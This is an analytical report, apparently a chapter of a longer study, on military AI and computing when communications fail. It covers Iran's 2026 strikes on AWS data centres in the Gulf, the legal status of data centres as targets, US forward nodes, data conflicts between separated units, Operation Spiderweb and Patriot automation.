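When Ukraine moved its data abroad in 2022, it relied on Russia not attacking the foreign data centres, but in 2026 Iran did attack data centres in the Gulf. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, in what the Americans call Operation Epic Fury, and Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March its Shahed-136 attack drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, could not determine whether that drone narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else. *Clouds of war* (2026),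 from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the strikes as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres of this kind.

### Damage and lost data

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate clusters of one or more data centres. If one zone fails, a customer's service can continue from another. The strikes badly impaired two of the UAE region's three zones.

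AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck a data centre and started a fire, according to 404 Media. The fire department shut off the mains power and the generators, and AWS expected to need several hours to reconnect the zone. It later reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* gives a second-hand account of an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider. In the worst-hit Dubai building, 14 server racks were out of service and five more were affected. Water had leaked in and the cooling had failed. A large data centre holds hundreds of racks or more, so if these figures are right, the water and the loss of power and cooling probably did more harm than the explosion.

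The third UAE zone kept running, but some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two, according to AWS notices collected in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*. Pingoru also records that on 2 March AWS estimated that restoring power in Bahrain would take at least a day, and suggested that customers copy their data out of the region if they could. AWS soon advised customers in both countries to move their work elsewhere. The Middle Eastern platform Careem moved overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back.

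Customers who waited had about a month before disruption to a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline in April. MongoDB, a database company with customers on AWS, warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that work hosted in Bahrain could no longer be changed, moved or backed up. Nobody could recover data that existed only there.

By 30 April AWS had estimated that repairs would take several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved. Work on the other two UAE zones continued, and in late October The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) still described Amazon as struggling with repairs. AWS has promised its next report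 on Bahrain for early 2027.

AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Availability zones (AZs) protect well against accidents, because a burst pipe in one building does not make a burst pipe in the next more likely. But an enemy who can reach one zone can usually reach the others, and can attack again a month later. A backup copy therefore protects against attack only if the same enemy cannot reach it.

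The UAE is considering dispersing a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country and putting some of it underground, according to Reuters reports cited by The Times of Israel and EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Dispersal would reduce the loss from any one strike, but every site would still be within range of Iranian drones. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive, described another option to The National, a "digital embassy", in which a provider would move a customer's cloud from a place such as Abu Dhabi to another country while the customer's own state kept sovereignty over it. Banks and some other customers would need their regulators' approval first, just as Ukraine had to change its law before it could move its registries. Oracle sells such services, so Watters has a commercial interest in the idea.

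### Did the strikes affect military AI?

Iranian state television linked the strikes to the data centres' support for enemy military and intelligence activities. The war also gave Iran reason to worry about American AI. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped US forces identify, locate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Buzatu treats this targeting and the strikes on AWS as linked but distinct episodes. No public evidence shows that the targeting software ran in the damaged buildings or that the strikes slowed it down.

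American rules make it unlikely that the sites stored US military data. According to Just Security, cloud contractors must keep such data inside the United States unless it is on Pentagon premises or an official authorises an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt think any military use is more likely to have involved running AI than storing data, since a nearby data centre gives quicker answers, but they found no public report of this either. The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon are in Iowa and Virginia and that Amazon does not disclose the location of its own. The armed forces of the UAE, Bahrain or Israel may have used the Gulf sites, but there is no public record of that.

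In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the fullest official account of the computing side of the war. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that American software had supported strikes on more than 13,000 targets. He acknowledged the attacks on Gulf data centres but did not mention any effect on US operations. This omission is only weak evidence that there was none, because he was presenting his office's successes to Congress.

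Iran may have had other motives. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* points out that data centres are expensive and matter to the economies of their host countries, so destroying one does economic harm whether or not it has a military use. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* adds the psychological impact of making people feel the conflict directly, and suggests that Iran may have wanted several effects at once.

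There is better evidence that Iran attacked American military links. Scanlon (2026) reported in Defense News that by 1 April Iran had struck radars, satellite communications and aircraft at at least seven US bases. Iranian launches had fallen by more than 90 per cent by late March, but the rest were aimed mainly at radar sites, satellite terminals, refuelling tankers and a radar aircraft. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, saw a deliberate effort to hit what American air power depends on. A Shahed drone can reach a satellite terminal in Bahrain that connects a unit to a data centre in Virginia, though the data centre itself is far out of range.

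### Are data centres lawful targets?

The law of armed conflict divides objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the same rule binds them as customary law.

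Iran holds that a data centre serving both the economy and military aims no longer has civilian immunity, an argument made in Mehr News Agency's *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* ("The shadow of war over the region's AI infrastructure"). Western lawyers accept much of this. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague told The Intercept that, on the dominant view, a whole facility can become a military objective once it contributes effectively to military action. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, said that a centre supporting the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, is targetable.

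The legal case against the strikes concerns the use of these particular buildings. Klonowska and Schmitt write in Just Security that the building itself must be serving the military or be expected to do so. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is not enough, nor is having once trained a model that the military now uses. The attacker must also know of the military use beforehand and, in case of doubt, presume that the building is civilian. According to Iranian media, the Revolutionary Guards attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but the law does not allow an attack to find out whether the target is lawful.

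On the public evidence, Iran's general argument is stronger than its justification for these strikes. A data centre running an air force's targeting software can be a lawful target, but nobody has shown that the ones Iran struck did. Secret intelligence could change that conclusion.

SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argues more broadly that data centres should not be lawful targets. But it also calls on governments and operators to take precautions so that data centres do not become lawful targets, which concedes that their use affects their legal status.

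Even when a building is a lawful target, the attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether that harm includes damage to the civilian part of the target itself. In a data centre with 1,000 racks, an air force might use 50 while banks and hospitals use the rest. The United States and Israel regard the whole building as a military objective, so the attacker would not have to weigh the loss of the other 950 racks, although harm to people and nearby buildings would still count. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh the civilian racks too and look for a narrower method, such as a cyberattack on the air force's servers. The American interpretation therefore gives America's enemies more freedom to bomb data centres that American forces share with civilians.

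Spreading military data across several sites also affects the legal calculation. If the air force in this example has copies elsewhere, the attacker gains little by destroying the 50 racks, and that small gain justifies less civilian harm. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also suggests that mixing military and civilian work in one building could raise legal concerns if it makes a strike more likely. An army that runs its own server in a truck avoids putting a bank's data at risk, though the truck is plainly a lawful target.

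### American forward nodes

The United States began moving to forward nodes before the strikes. Stanley testified that his office was continuing to install nodes for units supporting operations in the Middle East and was speeding up delivery of four more "in the coming days and weeks". The nodes connect to the Maven Smart System, software used in targeting, and supply it with current tactical data. Stanley did not specify which AI models the nodes run, how long they can work on their own or whether anyone had tested them with the link cut.

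He also outlined a longer-term plan, the "AI Arsenal", with three tiers. National centres of more than 100 megawatts (MW) will train the largest models on classified data. Regional centres of more than 10 MW will adapt models to local equipment and dialects. "Data centers in a box" of up to 1 MW are meant to analyse drone footage and signals even when completely disconnected. He did not say where the regional centres will be. One in the Gulf would be a fixed target, much like the data centres Iran hit.

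Distance is a greater problem in the Pacific. Bala Selvam became chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific in early 2025. He told an Amazon conference that the regional command's second-largest data centre is 9,000 miles from its headquarters in Hawaii, according to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI*. Data might also have to pass through Tampa or Washington for analysis before reaching the troops. Light travels 9,000 miles through optical fibre in about 70 milliseconds, so the volume of data and the extra stops probably matter more than the distance.

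Selvam began by finding out which computing tasks his command needed. He took away his colleagues' computers and made them work on whiteboards, then gave back each tool only when someone could explain what it was for. This gave him a list of the tasks that a small server would have to support. He and Joshua Hobgood, who leads AWS's sales of AI services to militaries, then planned to replace the nodes that each served a division with smaller ones for battalions.

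In the first version of their plan, the two men assumed that links would work "up to the point of a conflict scenario" and that most inference would run in Amazon's cloud. Units would then have depended on the cloud when they were most likely to lose it. Over the following months the men concluded that smaller models could do useful work on less power, so more inference could move to the nodes. Defense One reports no trial of the nodes with links cut. The evidence so far comes from the project's designer and a company that sells the equipment.

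Several companies sell deployable data centres, some of them in containers. Anduril has been developing one, Menace-I, for three years, and says that Navy ships have used it for mission planning and the Air Force has used it to prepare F-35 flights (The Washington Times, 2026). Armada also works with the Navy, and AWS says that nearly every combatant command has its Outpost system. But The Washington Times reports that these technologies have reached only the military's higher levels. Jake Steckler, a former Army pilot who now works at the research organisation GovAI, told the paper that the use of Claude and other language models in Maven was "all happening in a very central location".

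Eric Davis of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked whether forces at the front need so much computing power or whether current methods are just inefficient. Tom Keane, an Anduril executive, agreed that models must become more efficient but insisted that processing has to be close to the data. Both could be right, since a unit may need a local server, but a much smaller one than vendors want to sell.

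The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, built around Anduril's Lattice software. The 4th Infantry Division used it for a week of simulated battle at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Soldiers' tablets showed friendly forces, vehicles and buildings in real time. Some soldiers kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use the tablets. Connection problems, apparently unplanned, temporarily cut others off from parts of the system. Axios does not report how long the problems lasted or which functions still worked.

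The Marine Corps' Project Dynamis has done more work on weak communications links. *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (US Marine Corps, 2026) describes its part in an earlier exercise with the same Army division, at Fort Carson in March 2026. Special forces passed target data from a commercial network, through the division's systems, to a Marine Corps weapon. A mesh network carried data between the services. The Marines also worked on ways for lower-level units to use Maven data when communications were poor or denied, but published no results.

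They did report that sending rockets' flight paths digitally to other services' systems cut the time needed to clear airspace by "up to 80%". This could save minutes before each launch, but the figure is a maximum with no baseline, and it measures the benefit of good connections. The lead planner of a second team, in Charleston, said the team had learned how to arrange the flow of information "when operational conditions require on-premises solutions", but did not elaborate.

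| Effort | What runs near the unit | What still needs the centre | Tests with links cut | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven-linked nodes | Tactical data; models not specified | Data from elsewhere | None reported | In use in the Middle East |
| Pacific pilot | Small models for selected tasks | Further learning from units' data | None reported | More work moved to the nodes |
| Deployable data centres | Mission planning, according to vendors | Maven's language models | None reported | Some use by the Navy and Air Force, according to Anduril |
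| NGC2 | Tablets; split of processing not specified | Some functions, to judge by the lost access | Only unplanned losses reported | Some soldiers lost part of the system |
| Project Dynamis | Some on-premises processing; details not given | Maven data from higher levels | Work on weak links; no results published | Airspace cleared up to 80% faster |

None of these accounts gives results from a test in which the link was deliberately cut. A useful trial would have the same unit carry out the same task with a full link, a weak one and none, and would record the targets found, the mistakes made and the time taken. Those results would give the value of local processing, V_e, which is only assumed in the previous section.

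### Securing and supplying many small sites

The Army tried to build security into NGC2 from the start and excluded vendors that could not meet its requirements. Every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and security teams keep scanning it while it is in use. Army Cyber Command has tested the system's defences over the past year and passed its findings to the developers, though Axios does not list the findings.

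Two problems did become public. In the first, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. The result has not been published. In the second, an earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. At the commanders' insistence, vendors redesigned the login so that soldiers log in once and further checks run in the background. This improved security as well as convenience, since soldiers who can't log in under fire will look for ways around the password.

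Automatic quarantine is harder to rely on when a unit is cut off. In a connected exercise, specialists can examine the suspect application and restore it, but an isolated battalion might lose its artillery software to a false alarm and have nobody present who is qualified to reverse the quarantine. Planners therefore have to decide beforehand who in the battalion may override it, and for which applications.

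Dispersal also multiplies the maintenance. If ten nodes each run 40 applications, there are 400 installations to keep up to date instead of 40. A node that has been offline for two weeks will also have missed two weeks of security updates. Connecting it immediately could expose the rest of the network, but updating it first leaves the unit waiting. (The models on it age as well, a problem for the next section.)

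Forward nodes also need fuel for power. A node drawing 1 MW uses 24,000 kilowatt-hours a day. If a generator gets about four kilowatt-hours from a litre of diesel, that takes 6,000 litres, and ten such nodes need 60,000 litres, or about two large tanker loads. A 20-kilowatt node needs only about 120 litres a day. Davis's question about efficiency therefore matters in practice, because every unnecessary processor near the front adds to the fuel that convoys must carry. Each node also needs guards and someone who can repair it, and its generator may help the enemy find it.

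The enemy may also capture a node. Encryption can protect the data on its disks if the machine is off, but a running server has to hold its keys in memory, where captors might be able to read them. They might then learn where friendly units are, test decoys against the stored model, or use the node's credentials to send false reports to the rest of the force. Giving each node only the data its unit needs limits the loss, but it also leaves the unit with less data if the link fails.

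Expiring credentials are a common safeguard, but choosing how long they should last is difficult. If a battalion must renew them through headquarters every 24 hours and is cut off for three days, it loses access to its own system after the first day. If they last a month, a captor may be able to use them for up to a month. Headquarters can cancel a captured node's credentials early, but other nodes that are cut off won't receive the cancellation and may keep accepting messages from the captured node. A reasonable compromise would let a node with expired credentials keep serving its own unit while other nodes reject its messages until someone has checked it.

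### When separated records disagree

Nodes that work alone will make different changes to their copies of the same records. While a link is down, each copy of a distributed database must either refuse changes, which keeps the copies consistent, or accept them and risk a conflict. A battalion in combat can't stop recording what it sees, so forward nodes have to accept some conflicts and resolve them later.

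Suppose two battalions, north and south, share a record of an enemy rocket launcher marked "active", and the link between them fails. At 10.05 the northern battalion destroys the launcher and changes the record to "destroyed". At 10.20 a southern drone sees a launcher in the same place and confirms it as "active". When the link returns, the software has two versions of the record.

The simplest rule is to keep the latest change, which here is "active". That is correct if the enemy has brought up a second launcher, but wrong if the drone saw the wreck. The rule also depends on the servers' clocks agreeing. If the southern server's clock runs 20 minutes fast, its entries can overwrite newer ones from the north.

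A better method counts changes instead of comparing times. Each record starts at (0,0), where the first number counts changes made in the north and the second counts changes made in the south. The northern version is now (1,0) and the southern one (0,1). Neither includes the other's change, so the software detects a conflict and can show both versions to a person. If the southern battalion had received the northern report before making its own change, its version would have been (1,1), which includes (1,0) and can safely replace it. The software can tell from the counters that two people changed the record without seeing each other's changes, but not which of them was right.

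Someone has to settle these conflicts, often just as a backlog of messages arrives. Software can reduce the work by storing observations separately from conclusions. The database can then keep both "northern crew reports a hit at 10.05" and "southern drone reports a launcher at 10.20" as accurate records of what was reported, and leave only the launcher's current state in question. The database still needs a way to recognise duplicates, or it will count one tank seen by two battalions as two.

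For some records, merging after the link returns is too late. Suppose both battalions can call on the same six long-range rockets, and each promises four to its own companies while the link is down. The database can later detect the mistake, but by then a company may have attacked expecting rockets it will not get. If the stock is divided beforehand, each battalion can commit three rockets without asking and neither will promise rockets that do not exist, although one may run out while the other has some to spare.

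No-strike lists need a different rule. If the northern battalion adds a school while the link is down, the merged list should keep it even if the southern copy is newer and lacks it. Only someone with the authority to remove an entry should be able to do so. This will sometimes protect a building for longer than necessary, but wrongly dropping one from the list could kill the people inside. Until the link returns, however, the southern battalion will not know that the school is on the list.

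## Operation Spiderweb: what can be put in place before a link fails

A unit that loses its link can use only what it already has. The forward nodes described in the previous section hold data and software. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine prepositioned weapons by sending trucks loaded with small drones towards five Russian air bases, some more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. These were first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from an onboard camera. Their main targets were the bombers that launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities.

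### Eighteen months of preparation

Operation Spiderweb took one year, six months and nine days from the start of planning to the attack, according to President Zelensky, as reported in Axios' *How Ukraine's "Spiderweb" ensnared Russia* (2025). The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) ran the operation and later described parts of it. Its agents set up a haulage company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, rented an office and warehouses, and bought five trucks, according to the SSU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*. Their hired drivers carried ordinary cargo, which supported the cover story. The drones entered Russia first, followed by wooden cabins, according to the SSU's *SSU will strike the enemy where they consider themselves unreachable*. Inside Russia, the agents hid the drones under the cabins' roofs and loaded the cabins onto the trucks.

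Each cabin had its own batteries and solar panels. Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the service, explained that the drones had to be fully charged even if the attack took place in winter, at below minus 40 degrees. Some of this equipment was under sanctions, and he said getting the cabins into Russia was especially difficult.

The attack slipped by a month. Maliuk told RBC-Ukraine that he had planned it for before 9 May, but the lorry drivers went drinking over Easter and the May holidays and his people could not reach them. The first link to fail was therefore ordinary contact between the planners and the drivers, who did not know what they were carrying.

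The agents left Russia before the drivers set off for the air bases, so presumably nobody was on hand after that to repair a cabin or deal with a breakdown. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that one load never arrived because its munitions exploded on the way to the Ukrainka base in the far east. Maliuk spoke of 150 drones and Zelensky of 117. The difference of 33 is about one truckload, so the lost truck may explain it.

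### How the pilots stayed in contact

The pilots controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone networks, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. Maliuk said the pilots gathered at a control point, which was probably in Ukraine.

Ukraine used Russia's mobile network, so it didn't have to build its own near the bases. Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, adds that the control signals were hard to detect among civilian phone traffic. Russia could have broken the link by switching off mobile data around the bases, but it would have needed to know that an attack was coming. Ukraine could accept that risk because the link had to work only for one surprise attack, but a brigade that needs its link every day for months can't.

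The drones also carried ArduPilot, a free autopilot program popular with hobbyists. It keeps an aircraft stable and can fly it between points the operator set in advance. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) credits it with keeping drones on their paths when pilots temporarily lost the signal. Janes thinks pilots probably took manual control once the drones reached the airfields.

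### What the AI did

The Security Service of Ukraine claimed more than this in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*. It said that some drones lost their signal and switched to a pre-planned route "using AI", and that the warhead activated automatically once the drone reached its specific target.

Ordinary autopilots can fly a preset route without what is now called AI. A drone would need image recognition to pick out a bomber with its camera and steer into it without a pilot, and it is unclear from the statement whether any drone did that. Ukraine reportedly trained recognition software on old Soviet bombers in its aviation museums. CSIS thinks such software probably helped the pilots aim, but says there is "no public confirmation" of autonomous strikes. Borsari also found no direct evidence of AI guidance in the final phase, and describes human operators steering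 towards weak points that planners had marked beforehand.

On this evidence, people flew most or all of the final approaches, and the autopilot covered some gaps in the signal. The service did not say how many drones lost their link or how many of those hit anything. Spiderweb is therefore good evidence for prepositioning weapons and power, but poor evidence that a drone can complete an attack alone. (A later section covers drones designed to do so.)

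TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) notes that Russian crews lay tyres on their bombers' wings to confuse image-matching weapons. If the museum reports are true and the software was trained only on clean museum aircraft, it might not recognise a bomber covered in tyres.

### What the attack destroyed

The security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, most of them beyond repair. Janes compared the attack videos with satellite images from before and after, and counted 12 aircraft destroyed (seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one An-12 transport), two damaged and eight possibly damaged. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gives the same list of destroyed aircraft and finds no evidence that Ukraine destroyed any of the newer Tu-160 bombers it also claimed to have hit. In RUSI's *How Ukraine pulled off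 an audacious attack deep inside Russia* (2025), Justin Bronk estimates 12 bombers, one more Tu-95 than Janes counted.

Officials gave similar figures for aircraft destroyed and disagreed mainly about how many were damaged. Two US officials said about ten were destroyed and up to 20 hit, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). A senior NATO official said 40 were damaged, of which at least 10 to 13 were destroyed, according to Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025). Damage is harder to confirm than destruction because shrapnel holes may not show in a satellite image.

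According to Reuters (2025), a Russian deputy foreign minister said that the aircraft were only damaged and that Russia would restore them, but satellite images show burnt-out wrecks. Russia cannot build replacements because both bomber types went out of production decades ago.

| Air base | What independent analysts found |
|---|---|
| Belaya, Siberia | Three Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 destroyed |
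| Olenya, in the Arctic | Four Tu-95MS and one An-12 destroyed |
| Ivanovo, north-east of Moscow | Drones reached two A-50 radar aircraft; no proof that either was destroyed |
| Dyagilevo, south-east of Moscow | No obvious damage |
| Ukrainka, far east | Attack failed on the way |

All the confirmed destruction was at two of the five bases. Even if the drones damaged the A-50s at Ivanovo, the damage may have had little military value, although the aircraft were correctly identified. TWZ points out that they had badly weathered radar domes and that at least one lacked some of its engines, so they may already have been out of service.

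### An inventory of what to preposition

Public accounts of Spiderweb mention hardware, power, preset routes, pictures of the targets and possibly the weights of a recognition model. A force that has to fight for weeks with broken links needs to put more than this in place beforehand.

| Item | If it is missing | If it is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and power | The unit cannot run its software or launch its drones | Worn batteries hold less charge; old processors may not run new models |
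| Model weights | People have to examine every image themselves | The model misses new decoys, camouflage and vehicles |
| Maps and imagery | A drone without satellite navigation has nothing to compare the ground with | Routes lead over new air defences or to places the enemy has left |
| Target lists | The unit has to find its own targets | It attacks empty positions, or whoever has since moved in |
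| No-strike lists | The unit does not know which buildings to spare | It may attack a new hospital or shelter |
| Identification codes and keys | Friendly aircraft may look hostile; the unit cannot read coded messages | The effect is the same, and may begin at a set hour |
| Software updates | Known faults and security holes stay open | The update may not install, or may undo a later correction |
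| Orders with limits and an expiry time | The unit stops, or guesses what its commander would allow | It carries out a plan that the commander has dropped |

Some of these failures are easy to notice. A crew with a flat battery or an expired key finds out as soon as it tries to work, and can ask for a replacement. But an old no-strike list opens normally and looks complete. Missing identification codes can also mislead without warning, and they played a part in an American air defence battery's mistake in 2003, which the next section describes. Every stored item should therefore carry a date that its users can see, and planners should first check the items that can fail without warning.

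The items also have to be compatible with one another. A new recognition model may need newer software than the node has, and target coordinates from one map may be some metres off on another. If a courier brings only half of a new set, the unit may be worse off than it was with the complete old set. It should keep the old versions until it has tested the new ones together.

### How stored items age

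Suppose that items of some kind, such as the known positions of enemy vehicles, become invalid at a constant rate. If their mean life is τ days, the share still valid after t days is:

Share valid = e^(−t/τ)

With a mean life of 14 days, about 61 per cent of items are still valid after 7 days, 37 per cent after 14, and 12 per cent after 30. These numbers are illustrative. A planner would have to estimate the mean life from records of how often such items have changed, and it would differ greatly between items. After a week, 98 per cent would still be valid if the mean life were a year, as it might be for a map of roads, but only about 0.1 per cent if it were one day.

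An operation usually needs several items at once. If it depends on five that change independently, each with a mean life of 14 days, the chance that all five are still valid after a week is 8 per cent.

In practice, changes are abrupt because people decide to make them. An army changes its identification codes at a fixed hour, and every copy of the old ones becomes useless at once. When a brigade moves, its vehicles move too, so a list of fifty positions may go from nearly all correct to nearly all wrong within a day. The enemy also adapts after an attack. Spiderweb took eighteen months to prepare, but once Russian police knew to look inside wooden cabins, a second set of trucks would have immediately lost much of its value.

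The formula helps decide how often to refresh a large stock of different items. For a single important item, it is better to ask what event would make it wrong and how a unit without a link would find out.

### Update cycles

An update is already partly out of date when it arrives, because collecting the data, retraining the model and testing it take time. If this work takes ten days and a new model arrives every 14 days, the unit's model reflects conditions from 10 to 24 days earlier. With the same mean life of 14 days, the share of its information that is still valid falls from 49 per cent on the day it arrives to 18 per cent just before the next one. If the engineers cut the preparation to three days and send a model every week, the share falls from 81 to 49 per cent, so its lowest value is about the same as the slower cycle's highest.

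John Brennan and Adarsh Kulkarni of Scale AI, a company that works on military AI, describe such a cycle in a fictional battle published by the Modern War Institute at West Point. Robot dogs guarding a command post raise the alarm when a bear stands on its hind legs, and they miss an enemy sensor disguised as a bird. Specialists gather images from many units, add the bears and the false bird to the training data, and retrain the model. They test it first on a few dogs, including some in areas where bears caused the most false alarms, and release it to the rest only when the results are good.

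In the story, the force could make hundreds of such updates every two weeks. That figure is the ambition of people whose company would benefit from the work. A two-week cycle might also be too slow for the pace of change that Kaluderovic describes in Ukraine. If an enemy could defeat each new model in four days, the unit would have a beaten model for ten days out of every fourteen.

Testing limits how much faster the cycle can go. An engineer can save a day or two by releasing a model without first trying it on a few machines, but a faulty model could then reach every unit at once. If links fail right afterwards, the units won't be able to receive a corrected one.

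### What can travel on a disk

In Brennan and Kulkarni's story, the dogs send back far more data than they receive. Their model takes up 40 to 60 megabytes, and an update takes up five to ten. At 20 Mbps, the rate used earlier for a Starlink terminal, a ten-megabyte update takes four seconds to send. Even a poor radio link of 10 kilobits per second could deliver it in a little over two hours. But a dog that detects a possible human produces 720 gigabytes of recordings an hour, which would take 80 hours to send back at 20 Mbps. The fictional division's supply vehicles therefore collect the recordings and pass them on using physical storage.

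A real battalion without a link could do the same. Whoever brings its fuel and food can also bring maps, imagery, models, software, keys, no-strike lists and written orders, and can take recorded video away for the next round of training. A two-terabyte disk on a two-hour drive moves data at an average of about 2,200 Mbps, as much as 110 such terminals, but the unit receives nothing until the truck arrives.

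The effect of that delay depends on how fast the item goes out of date. A model with a mean life of 14 days loses about four per cent of its validity during a 12-hour journey, while a report on a moving tank becomes worthless. Couriers are therefore poorly suited to carrying warnings or live positions, and relying on them to cancel an attack is dangerous.

The enemy may also capture the courier or tamper with the disk. Encryption protects the contents, and a digital signature lets the battalion check that an update came from headquarters and that nobody has altered it. The battalion needs keys to read the disk and check the signature, so it must have them before the courier sets out.

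### Fixed bases and moving targets

Air bases suit this kind of preparation because runways, fuel stores and parking areas do not move. Ukraine could lose a month because drivers were absent and still send the trucks to the same places. Aircraft move between bases, and CSIS notes that Russia had transferred many of its Tu-95MS bombers to Olenya. But a large bomber needs a long runway and usually stands in the open for days. Janes used a satellite image from 29 May to locate two Tu-22M3 bombers at Olenya, and video shows drones landing on them on 1 June.

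Spiderweb's planners could therefore load information that changed slowly in advance, such as the airfield's position and the route to it. The pilots' live video showed what changed fastest, namely which aircraft were there and exactly where they stood. If the link failed late in the flight, a drone could continue towards a parking area where it had some chance of finding a bomber.

A gun that moves after firing gives the attacker no such second chance. If it drives off at 30 kilometres an hour, after ten minutes it could be anywhere within five kilometres, a circle of 79 square kilometres. After twenty minutes the circle covers 314 square kilometres, because the area to search grows with the square of the report's age. Roads, rivers and woods reduce the real area, but a preset route to the gun's old position would still be nearly useless. This is the difficulty in Kaluderovic's Kharkiv scenario.

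A nearby server or a drone that searches on its own could help, as the first section explained. Planners can also attack something the guns depend on that moves less often or not at all, such as an ammunition store or a bridge.

### Orders that expire

An order loaded in advance should include the task, the area, the limits and the time at which permission ends. It also has to specify what the machine does then, such as return, land or make its weapon safe.

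In Spiderweb, people kept control of the launch by opening the roofs remotely, so any preset route had to stay valid only for the short flight to the airfield. If the planners had instead set a timer in April for an attack in early May, the roofs might have opened in a warehouse yard in Chelyabinsk, because the drivers were missing. The attack came just before a second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. If a ceasefire had been signed, drones with orders to wait indefinitely for a suitable moment to attack could have broken it.

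The expiry time should depend on which assumption in the order will fail first. A commander might let a drone search a valley for artillery on the assumption that no friendly troops are there. If friendly infantry will enter at 18.30, the permission might end at 18.00, even though the target list could be good for a week and the map for a year.

A short time limit lets the enemy defend itself easily by jamming the link and waiting, while a long one increases the chance of an attack that nobody wants any more. The commander can reduce this conflict by setting different time limits for different permissions. The drone might be allowed to attack until 18.00 but to keep watching until its battery runs low, because an outdated permission to watch does much less harm. It also needs its own clock, since an enemy that can fake satellite time signals could otherwise make an old order look current.

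Entries on a no-strike list, by contrast, should not expire. A unit cut off for a month would then still be allowed to attack only a few targets, but it would have to avoid every protected place on its original list.

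## Patriot batteries in 2003: automatic air defence without full communications

An air defence crew sometimes has to act within seconds. If a radar detects an incoming missile 100 kilometres away, flying at two kilometres a second, the crew and its equipment have 50 seconds to confirm the detection, classify the object, decide whether to fire and get an interceptor to it. A call to headquarters could use up most of that time, so air defence forces began letting machines fire decades before the current wave of AI.

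The time left for the decision itself is shorter:

Time to decide = (R − d)/v − d/u − c

R is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, v is the missile's speed, d is the distance from the battery at which the interceptor must meet it, u is the interceptor's average speed, and c is the time the equipment needs to confirm and classify the track (the radar's record of a moving object). Suppose the interceptor averages one kilometre a second and must meet the missile 15 kilometres out, and that classification takes ten seconds. The missile reaches the meeting point after 42.5 seconds. Subtracting 15 seconds for the interceptor's flight and ten for classification leaves 17.5 seconds to decide. If the radar detects the missile only at 60 kilometres, the result is minus 2.5 seconds, and even an instant decision comes too late.

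An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second leaves 315 seconds under the same assumptions. A crew that mistakes an aircraft for a missile therefore also loses most of the time in which it could have discovered the mistake. (The interceptor and classification figures are invented for illustration.)

### Modes and weapons control orders

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a typical battery has a radar, a control station, several launchers, and generators and other support vehicles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps with the engagement but does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator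 can still abort the missile in flight.

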